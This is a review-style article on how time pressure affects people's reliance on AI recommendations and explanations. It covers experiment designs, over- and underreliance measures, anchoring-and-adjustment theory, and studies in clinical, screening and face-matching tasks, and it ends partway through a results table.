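# AI explanations and recommendations when decision time is short

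## What it means to decide with AI help against a deadline

In AI-assisted decision making, a computer system proposes an answer and a person makes the final choice. Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024) observe in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* that most research on this arrangement has let people take as long as they like. Emergency doctors and air crews often have limited time to decide.

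Suppose an emergency physician has 30 seconds to decide whether a patient with chest pain needs an immediate scan. A screen shows the AI's recommendation, "scan", above a paragraph of reasons, which is the explanation. She would prefer to take two minutes, so she is under time pressure, which means that a limit on decision time, whether enforced or only displayed, is shorter than she would choose. Reading the paragraph and comparing it with the patient's chart takes perhaps 15 of the 30 seconds, during which she cannot examine the patient. The time and effort she needs to test the recommendation using the explanation is the explanation's checking burden.

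If the physician follows a wrong recommendation, that is overreliance, and if she rejects a right one, that is underreliance. Appropriate reliance means following right recommendations and rejecting wrong ones. She may also be subject to anchoring, which is staying too close to the first answer one sees or forms. If the AI recommends a scan, she may not move far enough from that answer when the chart suggests otherwise. If she had already decided against a scan, she might cling to that decision instead. Her hospital wants her to be quick as well as right, so it cares about the accuracy-time tradeoff, which is how much accuracy she gains or loses for each second she spends or saves. It also hopes for complementarity, where physician and AI together are more accurate than either alone.

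### How experimenters impose a deadline

The bluntest way to impose a deadline is a hard cut-off. The case disappears after, for example, 30 seconds, and later answers do not count. Everyone faces the same limit, but the experimenter loses slow answers or gets guesses instead, probably more often on hard cases.

When participants can run past a countdown, no answers are lost to the time limit. Swaroop and colleagues displayed a "recommended time" of 60 seconds for each puzzle. The digits turned orange with ten seconds left and red at zero, then went negative, but participants could keep working. A second timer counted down the whole work session. Participants who saw no timers had sessions of the same length, so the timers added urgency without reducing the time available.

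Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024), in *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, used a harsher variant with 28 pathology experts, who estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images. The countdown lasted ten seconds, roughly the average time per image of the fastest participant in a pilot test. The experts could still enter an estimate after the countdown ended, but the image blurred after 7.5 seconds, so they could not keep examining it clearly.

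Experimenters can create time pressure by paying only for answers given before a deadline. In *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Haduong and Smith (2024) paid participants a 50-cent bonus for each correct answer, but in the time-pressure condition they paid it only if the answer came within 30 seconds. After that, a correct answer earned no more than a wrong one, so participants no longer had a financial reason to hurry or to be careful.

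*Deciding Fast and Slow* (Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) used a fixed viewing time. Participants had 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds to predict whether a student would pass a course, and could not move on until the time ran out. The shorter times may well put people under time pressure, while the longest may only make them wait.

Countdowns, speed bonuses and fixed viewing times give participants different incentives to skip an explanation. Under a countdown, skipping it leaves more time for the rest of the task, and under a speed bonus it can earn the participant more money. With a fixed viewing time, skipping saves no time, so someone who has already decided may as well keep reading. Fixed viewing times also prevent researchers from measuring how long people would have taken, which leaves out the time side of the accuracy-time tradeoff. A result from one method is therefore only suggestive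 about the others.

### What the screen shows, and in what order

An explanation is anything on the screen meant to show why the AI proposes its answer. In experiments with text, the most common kind is highlighting. The software estimates how strongly each word pushed the AI towards its answer and colours the words accordingly. For the physician, the screen might highlight "sudden onset" in the notes and one of the blood results. She can take this in at a glance, but it only shows her what influenced the AI, and she still has to judge whether it should have.

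A checkable rule or intermediate step gives a clinician something definite to verify. The screen might read "scan, because the patient has signs of a clot in the leg", and she can look at the leg. Swaroop and colleagues used explanations of this kind in a puzzle about prescribing medicine to aliens, where each explanation named an intermediate symptom. Some explanations combine several forms. Rosbach and colleagues showed pathologists one cell the AI classed as a typical tumour cell and one it classed as a typical healthy cell. The pathologists could also switch on coloured dots marking how the AI had classified the cells across the image.

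Generated text, such as the paragraph on the physician's screen, generally takes longer to read and may be only loosely related to the recommendation. Haduong and Smith asked ChatGPT to explain in under 50 words why a hotel review was genuine or deceptive, depending on the label a separate classifier had assigned. They note that the same review could receive an explanation for either label. A reader can still check the text against the facts it cites, but its fluency is not evidence that the recommendation is right.

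Human-factors research, the study of how people work with machines, usually uses the term "transparency" for how much of an aid's reasoning and expected outcomes the display shows. A transparent version of the physician's screen might list both options with the likely result of each. In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, Tatasciore and Loft studied transparency and time pressure together in a task where participants managed uninhabited vehicles with an automated aid. Transparency is a matter of degree, whereas most experiments on AI explanations only test whether giving an explanation makes a difference.

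The other choice is when to show all this. In the AI-before order, the person sees the AI's output together with the question, before answering. In the AI-after order, the person answers first, then sees the output and may revise. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, call these concurrent and sequential protocols, and the clinical-imaging experiment in *Who Goes First?* (2022) compared them as "one-step" and "two-step" workflows.

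AI-after has become the standard order in research on reliance. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used it and 4 used AI-before (some used both). Researchers use AI-after mainly because the first answer shows what the person would have done without the AI. With a deadline, though, forming and entering that first answer uses up scarce time. Swaroop and colleagues gave participants a separate 20 seconds to revise, so someone who used all the time allowed would spend 80 seconds on a puzzle, compared with 60 in the AI-before order.

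Rosbach and colleagues avoided adding a step to the timed decision by collecting the unaided estimates two weeks before the aided ones, on the same images. But some of the difference between the two estimates may be ordinary day-to-day variation.

### Measuring reliance

Suppose the physician sees 100 patients with chest pain and the AI is right about 80 of them. She answers each case, sees the recommendation, and answers again. The results are invented:

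| AI's recommendation | Her first answer | Cases | Final answer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 60 | 60 |
| Right | Wrong | 20 | 12 |
| Wrong | Right | 10 | 8 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | 0 |

Accuracy is the share of cases in which the final answer is right, here 80 out of 100. Her first answers were right in 70 cases, and the AI alone is right in 80. Her final answers are more accurate than her first ones but no more accurate than the AI's, so there is no complementarity.

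The next two measures need only the final answers:

Overreliance = wrong recommendations followed / all wrong recommendations = 12/20 = 60%

Underreliance = right recommendations rejected / all right recommendations = 8/80 = 10%

When a question has only two possible answers, these two figures and the AI's own accuracy fix the accuracy of the pair. Rastogi and colleagues write the relation in terms of how often the person agrees with the AI when it is right and when it is wrong:

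Accuracy = (share of right recommendations followed × share of recommendations that are right) + (share of wrong recommendations rejected × share of recommendations that are wrong)

For the physician, this gives an accuracy of 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.80. A more sceptical colleague who follows only 40% of the wrong recommendations but rejects 15% of the right ones has the same accuracy, 0.85 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.80. A deadline could therefore shift a doctor from one pattern to the other, and measuring accuracy alone would not reveal the change.

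In a yes-or-no task, anyone who rejects a wrong recommendation gives the right answer, but with more than two options they may choose a different wrong one. Definitions of overreliance also vary. Swaroop and colleagues gave half marks for a medicine that worked but was not the best available, and they counted following a recommendation for such a medicine as overreliance. Their overreliance rates are therefore not directly comparable with those from a yes-or-no task.

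Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, object to measuring reliance from final answers alone, because agreement with the AI may be coincidence. The physician's 60% overreliance shows the problem. In ten of the twelve cases she had already made the same mistake, and in only two did she abandon a right answer for a wrong recommendation. They propose two ratios for people who answer twice:

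Share of own errors corrected by right advice = wrong first answers changed to right after right advice / all wrong first answers that met right advice = 12/20 = 60%

Share of own right answers kept against wrong advice = right first answers kept after wrong advice / all right first answers that met wrong advice = 8/10 = 80%

Schemmer and colleagues call these ratios relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance, and higher is better for both. The same doctor who followed 60% of wrong recommendations kept 80% of her right answers when the AI contradicted them. Both figures are correct. The ratios leave out every case where the person's first answer and the recommendation agree, on the grounds that nobody can tell in those cases whether the person relied on the AI or on their own judgment. That is reasonable for measuring how well people distinguish good advice from bad, but it excludes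 the cases where the AI confirms a person's error, which Rosbach and colleagues set out to examine. Researchers have not agreed on which measures to use. Raees and Papangelis found ten studies that work from over- and underreliance and ten that use the two ratios. Schemmer and colleagues also reserve the phrase "appropriate reliance" for a stricter standard, which is met only when the person and the AI achieve complementarity.

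Numerical estimates need a different measure, the weight of advice:

Weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |AI's estimate − first estimate|

Weight of advice is how far a person moves from their first estimate towards the AI's, divided by the initial gap between the two. A pathologist who first estimates 40% tumour cells, sees the AI's 60% and settles on 55% has a weight of 15/20, or 0.75. A weight of 0 means that the person did not move, and 1 means that they adopted the AI's figure. If the pathologist overshoots to 65%, the weight is 1.25. Rosbach and colleagues instead divide the person's movement by the sum of that movement and the remaining distance to the AI's figure. Their variant also gives 0.75 in the first case but 0.83 in the second, and it never exceeds 1. Neither version accounts for whether the AI was right, so a high weight may be good or bad.

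### Comparing people with others or with themselves

In a between-subjects design, each participant works under only one condition, and the experimenter compares groups. Schemmer and colleagues, for example, showed highlighted words to 99 people and only a recommendation to another 100. In a within-subjects design, each participant works under every condition, and the experimenter compares each person's results across conditions. This removes differences in skill between groups and requires far fewer people, which helps when the participants are hard to recruit, as pathologists are.

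Within-subjects designs risk carry-over, and time pressure seems especially prone to it. People who have learned to work fast under a timer may keep working fast after it is removed. Swaroop and colleagues first switched timers on and off across four five-minute blocks for each of 159 participants. They saw habits from the timed blocks persist in the untimed ones, and then ran a second experiment in which each of 316 participants worked either with timers throughout or without them. Randomising the order of the conditions balances carry-over between them but does not remove it, and what remains will tend to shrink the measured effect of a deadline. A within-subjects experiment that finds no effect is therefore weaker evidence than a between-subjects experiment of similar precision that finds none.

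Many studies combine within-subjects and between-subjects designs. In Haduong and Smith's study, each of the 302 participants experienced every kind of pressure (within subjects) but saw only one kind of explanation, or none (between subjects).

### Two claims about hurried decisions

One claim is that explanations go unread or do harm under a deadline. If hurried people don't read an explanation, adding or removing it should make little difference to their answers. If it does harm, their accuracy should fall or their overreliance should rise when it is present. A study can test either possibility by comparing people with and without an explanation under the same deadline, then checking whether the difference changes when there is more time. Haduong and Smith's design allows this comparison, but Swaroop and colleagues' does not, because their recommendations always came with an explanation.

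The other claim is that the best moment for a recommendation depends on the time available. Testing it requires showing the AI's advice either before or after people give their own answer, with and without time pressure, to see whether the advantage of one order over the other changes as the deadline tightens. Showing that AI-before is faster or that AI-after reduces overreliance is not enough, since both could be equally true at any speed. Unlike with the first claim, the relevant experiment here is Swaroop and colleagues', which crossed order with time pressure. Haduong and Smith's participants always answered before they saw the AI's advice, so their experiment cannot compare the two orders.

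## Why a short deadline could change the value of an explanation

### Anchoring-and-adjustment

The oldest theory that bears on hurried decisions comes from the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. In 1974 they proposed that people estimate an unknown quantity by starting from an initial value, the anchor, and then adjusting it to take account of what they know, usually by too little. *Empirical evidence for resource-rational anchoring and adjustment* (Lieder, Griffiths, Huys and colleagues, 2018) describes one demonstration, in which Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune and asked people whether the United Nations had more or fewer African members than the number on the wheel. When people then estimated the exact figure, their answers leaned towards the wheel's irrelevant number.

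The wheel supplied an anchor from outside, as an AI's recommendation does, but people also make their own anchors. The encyclopedia entry *Anchoring effect* describes an experiment in which Tversky and Kahneman gave participants five seconds to estimate the product of the numbers one to eight. Those who saw the sequence begin 1 × 2 × 3 gave a median answer of 512, and those who saw it begin 8 × 7 × 6 gave 2,250. The right answer is 40,320. Nobody had time to finish, so people extrapolated from their first few products.

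Epley and Gilovich (2006), in *The Anchoring-and-Adjustment Heuristic*, found that people stop adjusting an estimate too soon because they settle on the first value that seems plausible, unless they are able and willing to look for a better one. Suppose a pathologist would accept any figure between 35% and 50% for the share of tumour cells in an image. She would stop at 50% if she worked down from an AI's estimate of 60%, but at 35% if she worked up from her own first guess of 30%.

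Time pressure could shorten this search by allowing fewer steps or by lowering people's standard for what counts as plausible. In *Perspective Taking as Egocentric Anchoring and Adjustment*, Epley, Keysar and colleagues (2004) asked participants to judge how someone else would see things, with the participants' own point of view as the anchor. Hurried participants stayed closer to their own view. This supports the theory, though judging another person's perspective is quite different from deciding whether to trust a machine.

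Stopping early can be reasonable, because each further adjustment to a guess takes time, and at some point that time matters more than the error it would remove. Lieder and colleagues tested this idea by asking participants to predict when a commuter's bus would leave, using the timetable and ten past departures. In some rounds, participants lost 30 points for every second they took. They moved on average 50.7% of the way from their starting guess to the correct answer when there was no time penalty, and 31.0% when there was. In a second experiment, the researchers supplied a starting point by first asking whether the bus would leave before or after a given time, and the figures were 37.2% and 28.2%. Penalties for error led people to adjust further, so they seemed to be trading speed against accuracy. Participants in the first experiment did not state their starting guesses, so the researchers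 estimated them from the pattern of errors.

A penalty for each second spent deciding gives people a reason to stop early, but a fixed deadline does not. Someone with a fixed 30 seconds gains nothing by answering in ten. A doctor with a queue of patients is closer to facing a per-second penalty, while a doctor with one patient and a countdown is closer to facing a fixed deadline.

Other evidence weakens the case for the theory. Röseler, Bögler and colleagues (2022), in *Replicating Epley and Gilovich*, ran three replications with 653 people in total. Anchoring was robust, but cognitive load (occupying people's minds with something else) did not change it. Load differs from time pressure, but it ought to cut adjustment short for much the same reason.

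Psychologists also disagree about whether people adjust from an anchor that somebody else supplies, as when an AI gives its recommendation first. Epley and Gilovich limited their account of adjustment to anchors that people generate themselves. Lieder and colleagues found adjustment from both kinds, as did Simmons, LeBoeuf and Nelson in *The Effect of Accuracy Motivation on Anchoring and Adjustment*. The main alternative explanation is that a supplied anchor makes people recall facts that agree with it. *Both Insufficient Adjustment and Selective Accessibility Exist in the Anchoring* allows that both processes may contribute. If selective recall causes most of the effect, extra seconds will help only people who use them to look for contrary evidence.

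With those reservations, the theory gives a different prediction for each order of advice. In the AI-before order, the recommendation is the anchor. A hurried physician has less time to move away from "scan", so she should follow the AI more often, whether it is right or wrong. In the AI-after order, the anchor is her own first answer, and hurry should make her more likely to keep it. She would abandon fewer right answers for bad advice, but she would also correct fewer of her own mistakes, and her first answers would probably be wrong more often because they were rushed.

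The AI-after prediction seems the less certain of the two because it ignores how confident the physician is in her first answer. In *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*, Zhang, Buchner and colleagues (2024) review earlier experiments and conclude that people rely on AI more when they find a decision hard. A physician who knows that her first answer was a rushed guess may be glad to give it up.

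### Weighing the case against the AI's advice

Rastogi and colleagues express anchoring on an AI as a distortion of Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a belief on new evidence. For the physician deciding about a scan, their model amounts to:

Odds in favour of a scan = (evidence from the case)^α × (evidence from the AI's output)^β × (prior odds)^γ

The prior odds are how likely she thought the patient was to need a scan before she looked at any evidence. Each of the other two terms is the probability of a piece of evidence if the patient needs a scan, divided by its probability if the patient does not. She orders the scan if the result is above 1.

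The exponents α, β and γ describe how heavily she weighs each ingredient. At 1, an ingredient gets its proper weight. Above 1 she gives it too much, between 0 and 1 too little, and at 0 she ignores it. If she anchors on the AI, β is above 1. If she shows confirmation bias, giving too much weight to what she already believed, γ is above 1. Picking out only the facts that suit one answer distorts α. Rastogi and colleagues also allow β to be strongly negative, for cases in which a weak argument for an answer pushes people towards the opposite one. A bad explanation might conceivably do that.

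In an example with invented numbers, a clinician starts with even odds that a patient needs a scan. The findings in the chart are three times as likely in a patient who does not need one, so they multiply the odds by 1/3. The AI recommends a scan. It is right 70% of the time, both for patients who need a scan and for those who don't, so its recommendation multiplies the odds by 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3. With every exponent at 1, the final odds are 0.78, and she correctly decides against the scan. If β, the exponent on the AI's recommendation, rises to 2, the odds become 1.81 and she orders the scan. She also orders it if β stays at 1 and α, the exponent on the chart findings, falls to 0.5, because the odds are then 1.35.

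So a hurried physician may follow the AI because she overrates it, or because she has not taken in the chart. Rastogi and colleagues measure anchoring by how often people agree with the AI, and agreement rises in both cases. They found that people rejected more wrong recommendations when they had longer to look, which either cause could explain. An explanation that directs her to the decisive line in the chart could make up for a low α, but it would do little if she has read the chart and defers to the AI anyway.

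The model has no term for time, so the idea that hurry raises β or lowers α has to come from elsewhere, such as anchoring-and-adjustment. The model also assumes that people take in the case and the AI's output independently. That is reasonable when the AI gives only a recommendation, but an explanation that highlights words changes how people read the case itself.

### More overreliance can mean higher accuracy

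If a deadline makes people follow the AI more, it is tempting to conclude that they decide worse. Whether they do depends on how good the AI is, as the accuracy formula for two-option choices shows. In symbols, it is:

Accuracy = a·r + (1 − a)(1 − w)

Here a is the AI's accuracy, r is the share of right recommendations followed, and w is overreliance. (When Rastogi and colleagues restate the formula with time included, the printed version omits the "1 −" before w, which would reward people for following bad advice.)

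Suppose time pressure raises r from 0.85 to 0.92 and w from 0.40 to 0.60. These figures are invented, but anchoring-and-adjustment predicts this pattern for the AI-before order.

| AI's accuracy (a) | Accuracy without hurry | Accuracy with hurry |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.725 | 0.660 |
| 0.7 | 0.775 | 0.764 |
| 0.9 | 0.825 | 0.868 |

Overreliance rises by half in every row, but decisions improve in the last row. Time pressure adds 0.07 to r and 0.20 to w, and the gain and loss cancel out when the AI's accuracy is 0.20/0.27, or about 74%. Above that accuracy, these particular people make better decisions under time pressure.

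Hurried people do better with a good AI because people are poor at choosing when to overrule it. When the AI is right 90 times in 100, an unhurried person rejects 13.5 right recommendations and only 6 wrong ones. Hurry prevents some of these rejections, most of which would have been mistakes. But the hurried person's accuracy of 0.868 is below the 0.9 that the AI would achieve alone, so there is still no complementarity.

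The illustration keeps r and w the same however accurate the AI is, although people will probably follow an AI more if they notice that it is good. The arithmetic still applies to explanations as well as deadlines. An explanation that only makes people agree with the AI more often, without helping them tell good advice from bad, will raise accuracy in an experiment with a very accurate AI and lower it in one with a mediocre AI.

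### What it takes to check an explanation

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, focus on how much work an explanation's content saves, while anchoring-and-adjustment largely leaves that content out. A person with an AI's recommendation can accept it, solve the task unaided, or use the explanation to check the recommendation. Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that people weigh the effort of each option against what they stand to gain. On this view, an explanation reduces overreliance when checking the recommendation takes clearly less effort than solving the task. If checking takes about as long as doing the task, people may as well accept the recommendation, and the explanation makes no difference.

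In an experiment with mazes, participants had to say which of four exits was the real one. A simulated AI proposed an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw its proposed route highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall, so anyone who traced the route could catch the error.

In the first study, with 340 people, the highlighted route did not detectably change overreliance on mazes of 10 × 10 squares, as the researchers expected. It reduced overreliance on 50 × 50 mazes, where finding the exit unaided takes a lot of effort. The researchers had also predicted a reduction on 25 × 25 mazes but did not find one, so an explanation apparently has to save a lot of effort to reduce overreliance.

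The second study used the same mazes but changed the explanation. Some people got the route as a written list of moves ("left, up, right"), which they had to trace square by square. On medium and large mazes, they followed wrong recommendations more often than people who saw the highlighted route. In the third study, an additional group of 15 people saw the line turn blue where it crossed a wall, and none of them followed a wrong recommendation. The group was very small, but the result suggests that people seldom accept an answer when they can see at a glance that it is wrong.

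The last two studies dealt with rewards. In one, participants overrelied on the AI less when a correct answer earned 50 cents than when it earned one cent. In the other, people chose between a larger payment without the explanation and a smaller one with it. They gave up about 17 more credits out of 100 for the highlighted route on medium mazes than on easy ones, and about 19 more for the highlighted route than for the written one.

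None of these studies had a deadline. Adding one imposes a second condition on a useful explanation:

- Reading time + checking time must be less than the time needed to solve the task unaided.
- Reading time + checking time must fit in the time left.

The emergency physician needs 15 seconds to check the AI's explanation and two minutes to work through the case herself. With no deadline she can do either, so the explanation is a convenience. With 30 seconds she can still check the explanation but can't work through the case, so the explanation may be worth more to her than it was with no deadline. With ten seconds she can do neither, so any time she spends on the explanation is wasted and would be better spent looking at the patient.

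If this is right, shortening a deadline makes an explanation more valuable up to a point, after which it loses its value. That point depends on how much work the explanation takes to check. A line that changes colour at a wall could still be useful with only a few seconds to decide, when a list of moves would take too long to check. The same explanation could therefore help at one deadline and be useless at a shorter one.

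Real decisions are somewhat less clear-cut. Thirty seconds with the chart may give the physician a fair idea of the answer without a full work-up, so reading the explanation has to be a better use of her time than that quick look. She also has to decide whether to read it before she knows how long it will take. If the last few explanations were a waste of time, she may reasonably skip this one.

### Some explanations cannot be checked at any speed

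A result from Zhang and colleagues at LMU Munich seems at first to be the reverse of the maze findings. They asked 200 people online to read short biographies and pick each person's profession from five options, such as surgeon or physician. Everyone saw the AI's recommendation with the biography, and about half also saw highlights on the words that had counted for or against that recommendation. There was no deadline. The study focused on 14 biographies that the AI got wrong, and the researchers rated the difficulty of each by how much participants disagreed about it without AI help.

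Explanations reduced overreliance on the easy biographies. The benefit shrank as the decisions got harder and disappeared for the hardest ones, where people with explanations followed the wrong recommendation slightly more often. The researchers had expected explanations to make no difference on easy decisions.

The evidence that the benefit shrinks with difficulty is moderate. The overall trend was statistically significant (p = 0.039). But when Zhang and colleagues sorted the biographies into easy, medium and hard, and compared each group of participants with their own choices without AI, they found no significant difference between people with and without explanations at any level.

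"Difficult" means different things in the two experiments. A large maze takes a lot of effort, but it has one clear answer, and a line through a wall is clearly wrong. A difficult biography is hard because it fits two professions, not because it takes more work to read. Highlighting the word "patients" shows what influenced the AI, but a reader who cannot tell whether the person is a surgeon or a physician has nothing to check it against. On an easy biography, the reader already knows the answer and can see when the AI has relied on the wrong word.

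Both results fit the idea that explanations help when people can use them to verify the recommendation. Zhang and colleagues' work adds a limit unrelated to speed. If the physician could not settle a borderline case in an hour, highlighted words will not let her settle it in 30 seconds, so the explanation loses little value under a deadline. Deadlines should most reduce the value of explanations that people could have checked with more time.

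### Explanations that persuade without being read

On the cost-benefit account, an explanation that nobody reads is harmless, but a rival idea is that it still persuades. A physician who sees a neat paragraph below a recommendation to scan may take its presence as a sign that the system is reliable, and follow the recommendation without reading the paragraph. A short deadline would make this worse, because the explanation would reassure her when she had no time to check it.

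The maze studies count somewhat against the idea that explanations persuade people just by being present. Vasconcelos and colleagues found no difference in overreliance between people who got the laborious written directions and people who got only a recommendation. However, this comparison was exploratory, and the researchers had deliberately removed features that might build trust. They called the AI's answers "suggestions" and gave no figure for its accuracy. A list of left and right turns also does less to make an AI seem competent than a fluent paragraph of medical reasoning does.

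Pham, Illingworth-Vera and Thomas (2026), in *AI interventions as hypothesis cues*, offer a different account of how explanations mislead. They argue that people can keep only a few possible answers in mind, and fewer under time pressure. An explanation that supports the AI's answer makes that answer vivid before the person has thought of alternatives. A physician who reads a persuasive case for a scan may never think of the muscle strain that would explain the pain equally well, even if she trusts the AI no more than before. Pham and colleagues expect the effect to be strongest when the explanation comes before the person's own judgment, and an explanation that names rival answers to have the opposite effect. Their paper is theoretical and reports no new experiment.

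These accounts are hard to tell apart if researchers record only how often hurried people follow the AI. Comparing people who chose to read an explanation with people who skipped it does not help much either, since the two groups may differ in skill or patience. A better experiment would control what people are able to read. Some participants, chosen at random, would glimpse an explanation for one second, long enough to notice it but too short to read. Others would have time to read a supportive explanation that offers nothing to check. Compared with showing a recommendation alone, in the AI-before order and under the same deadline, the accounts predict:

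| Account | One-second glimpse | Readable but uncheckable explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Cost-benefit | No change | No change |
| Sign of competence | People follow the AI more | People follow the AI more |
| Hypothesis cue | Little change | People follow the AI more |
| Anchoring-and-adjustment | No change | People follow the AI more, because reading uses up time |

Only the competence account predicts that a glimpse of an explanation will sway people. To distinguish the accounts in the last two rows, researchers could ask participants which other answers they had considered. Pham and colleagues predict that people will name fewer, even if their reported trust in the AI stays the same. Researchers could also give people who see no explanation less time to decide, subtracting the seconds that others spend reading one. If lost time is the whole problem, both groups should follow the AI equally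 often.

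## Experiments that shorten the deadline when the AI gives only a recommendation

The effect of a deadline is easiest to see when there is no explanation to read. In the experiments below, a computerised aid gives people an answer, such as "target present", without reasons, and the researchers vary how much time people have to decide. In most of these experiments, the researchers also set in advance how often the aid will be right.

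### Drone operators who did better in a hurry

*Automation dependency and performance gains under time pressure* (2008) is an early paper in a series by Rice and colleagues on automated aids. In *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure* (2009), Rice, Keller and colleagues asked people to detect targets in a simulated drone mission, varying the time allowed and how often the aid was right. People with less time depended on the aid more. Their overall performance improved when the aid was highly reliable and suffered when it was not.

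*Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* (Tunstall and Rice, 2013) describes a 2009 experiment by Rice and Keller in which people used a highly reliable aid. Time pressure improved their performance because, when they had enough time, they tended to ignore the aid's recommendations and did worse than it would have done alone. Under time pressure, they tended to comply, and they matched or beat the aid.

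*Retention of a time pressure heuristic in a target identification task* (2010) tested whether people go back to overruling an aid when they no longer have to hurry. Seventy-two students worked through two sessions with an aid that was right 95% of the time. They had to hurry in both sessions, in neither, in only the first, or in only the second. Those who had hurried in the first session did just as well in the second, whether or not they still had to hurry, and they kept complying with the aid even when they had time to overrule it.

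Anchoring-and-adjustment does not predict this result, since under that account people with more time should move further from the aid's answer. It seems more likely that time pressure made people try following the aid, and they learned that it worked. That habit would lead them to more errors if the aid later got worse, but the experiment did not test this. The result is also direct evidence of carry-over, which can hide a deadline's effect in within-subjects designs.

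Tunstall and Rice then varied both the time allowed and how hard the targets were to find. A shorter deadline helped less when the targets were easy to find. Someone who can spot a target unaided before time runs out has less to gain from the aid, and probably rejects fewer of its correct recommendations.

### Searching luggage and medical images

Rieger and Manzey (2020), in *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids*, looked for the same benefit in airport luggage screening and did not find it. Participants had either 4.5 or 9 seconds to inspect each X-ray, and worked without an aid, with a highly reliable aid, or with an unreliable one. In the first experiment, the recommendation came before participants inspected the X-ray, and time pressure made performance worse with or without an aid. In the second, the recommendation came after the inspection, and time pressure hurt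 only the people working without an aid. Neither experiment showed any overall improvement under pressure, and people with an aid mostly did worse than the aid would have done by itself.

*Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening* (Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey, 2021) measured whether hurried people checked each X-ray before following the aid, which accuracy scores don't measure. The whole image appeared for a fifth of a second and then turned grey. Participants used the mouse to move a small window, about 6% of the image in area, that revealed one part at a time, and the software recorded what percentage they had uncovered before they answered. This mouse-over method removes peripheral vision, and some of each image is empty background, so the differences between conditions are more informative than the percentages themselves.

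Forty-five novices had either five or ten seconds to search each bag for a weapon. For half the bags, they first saw a red or green signal from an aid that was right 85% of the time. Accuracy was 90.4% with ten seconds and 83.7% with five. When a bag held no weapon, people uncovered less of it when they had only five seconds, and also when they had the aid. But the researchers found no sign that time pressure made people depend on the aid more.

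Rieger and colleagues suggest that the much tighter deadlines in earlier experiments may have forced people to depend on their aids. Their own deadline was mild for many bags, since people with ten seconds took only 4.8 seconds on average to reach a correct answer. People also had little reason to follow the aid, since they were right 88.3% of the time without it and 86.3% with it. Most of the extra errors under time pressure were missed weapons, some of which may have been late answers that the scoring treated as "no threat".

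In *Understanding the Impact of Time Pressure and Automation Support*, Rieger and Manzey used the mouse-over method with a highly reliable aid. Participants searched for target letters in simulated medical images. Time pressure changed from image to image in one experiment and between blocks of images in the other. The researchers measured sensitivity, which is how well people distinguish images with a target from images without one, regardless of any general tendency to answer yes or no. In both experiments, high time pressure lowered sensitivity when participants worked without the aid, but did not detectably lower it when they had the aid.

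People searched less when they were short of time and when they had the aid. Rieger and Manzey take this as a sign that people followed the recommendations without checking them thoroughly. But at every level of time pressure, person and aid together had lower sensitivity than the aid alone. Someone who followed every recommendation would have matched the aid, so people must sometimes have overruled it when it was right, perhaps after looking at only part of the image. Rice and Keller's participants did not make that mistake when hurried.

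### Planted errors in predictions about students

Rastogi and colleagues planted errors in an AI's output to measure directly how often people accept wrong recommendations, which overall performance does not show. They recruited 47 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to predict whether students would pass a class. Participants saw ten facts about each student, such as absences, past failures and weekly hours of study. They first practised on 15 students and learned the right answer each time. The researchers told them that the AI was 85% accurate, which was true of the practice cases.

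In the test, participants judged 36 more students, with the AI's prediction on the screen from the start. They worked through four blocks of nine students. Each block had a different time limit per student (10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds), and the order of the limits was random. The researchers planted eight errors by reversing the displayed prediction for students whom the AI had classified correctly with moderate confidence, so a trained participant had good reason to disagree with them.

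Overreliance, the share of planted errors that participants accepted, fell from 52% when they had 10 seconds to 33% when they had 25. The drop was about one percentage point per extra second, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.1 to 1.8 points, so the true effect could be close to zero or almost twice the estimate. The sample is also small, since each person saw only two planted errors at each time limit, for a total of 94 judgements per limit.

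Rastogi and colleagues overstated the AI's accuracy to encourage anchoring. Its real accuracy was 66.5% on the pool of students from which they drew the test cases. With the planted errors included, its predictions were right for only 58.3% of the students that participants saw. They defend the mismatch as realistic because an AI can be less accurate than advertised on cases unlike those it was trained on. But people who know that an AI is wrong about four times in ten would probably follow it less at any speed, and extra time might then have a larger or smaller effect.

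For the 28 students without planted errors, participants disagreed with the AI only about 10% of the time, whatever the time limit. The AI was wrong about seven of these students, so participants must have accepted more than half of those mistakes. Extra time helped them reject errors they already knew enough to spot, but there is no sign that it helped with the rest.

The gain in overall accuracy was modest because planted errors made up only 8 of the 36 cases. Rejecting 19 percentage points more of them would add about four right answers per 100 student answers, if accuracy on the other cases stayed the same. Allowing an extra 15 seconds for each of those 100 answers would take 25 minutes in total.

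People with more time could also take in more of the ten facts, so the improvement may not be due to weaker anchoring. A group working without the AI would have helped separate the two causes, but the experiment did not include one.

### When hurried people have more mistakes to correct

Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, recorded people's answers before showing them the AI's. They showed 129 people pairs of photographs and asked whether each pair showed the same person. The photographs disappeared after two, five or ten seconds, but participants could take as long as they liked to answer, so the limit applied only to viewing time. Participants then saw the answer from a simulated face-recognition system and gave a final answer without seeing the photographs again.

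People usually take five or six seconds over such a pair without a deadline, so the ten-second condition put them under little pressure. The system was right for 92.3% of the pairs, and the researchers told participants this. The first-answer figures below are calculated from the averages that Hua and colleagues report.

| Viewing time | First answers right | Final answers right | Gain in percentage points | Answers changed |
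|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 62.8% | 77.6% | 14.8 | 17.7% |
| 5 seconds | 65.5% | 79.3% | 13.8 | 17.0% |
| 10 seconds | 67.6% | 79.8% | 12.2 | 14.8% |

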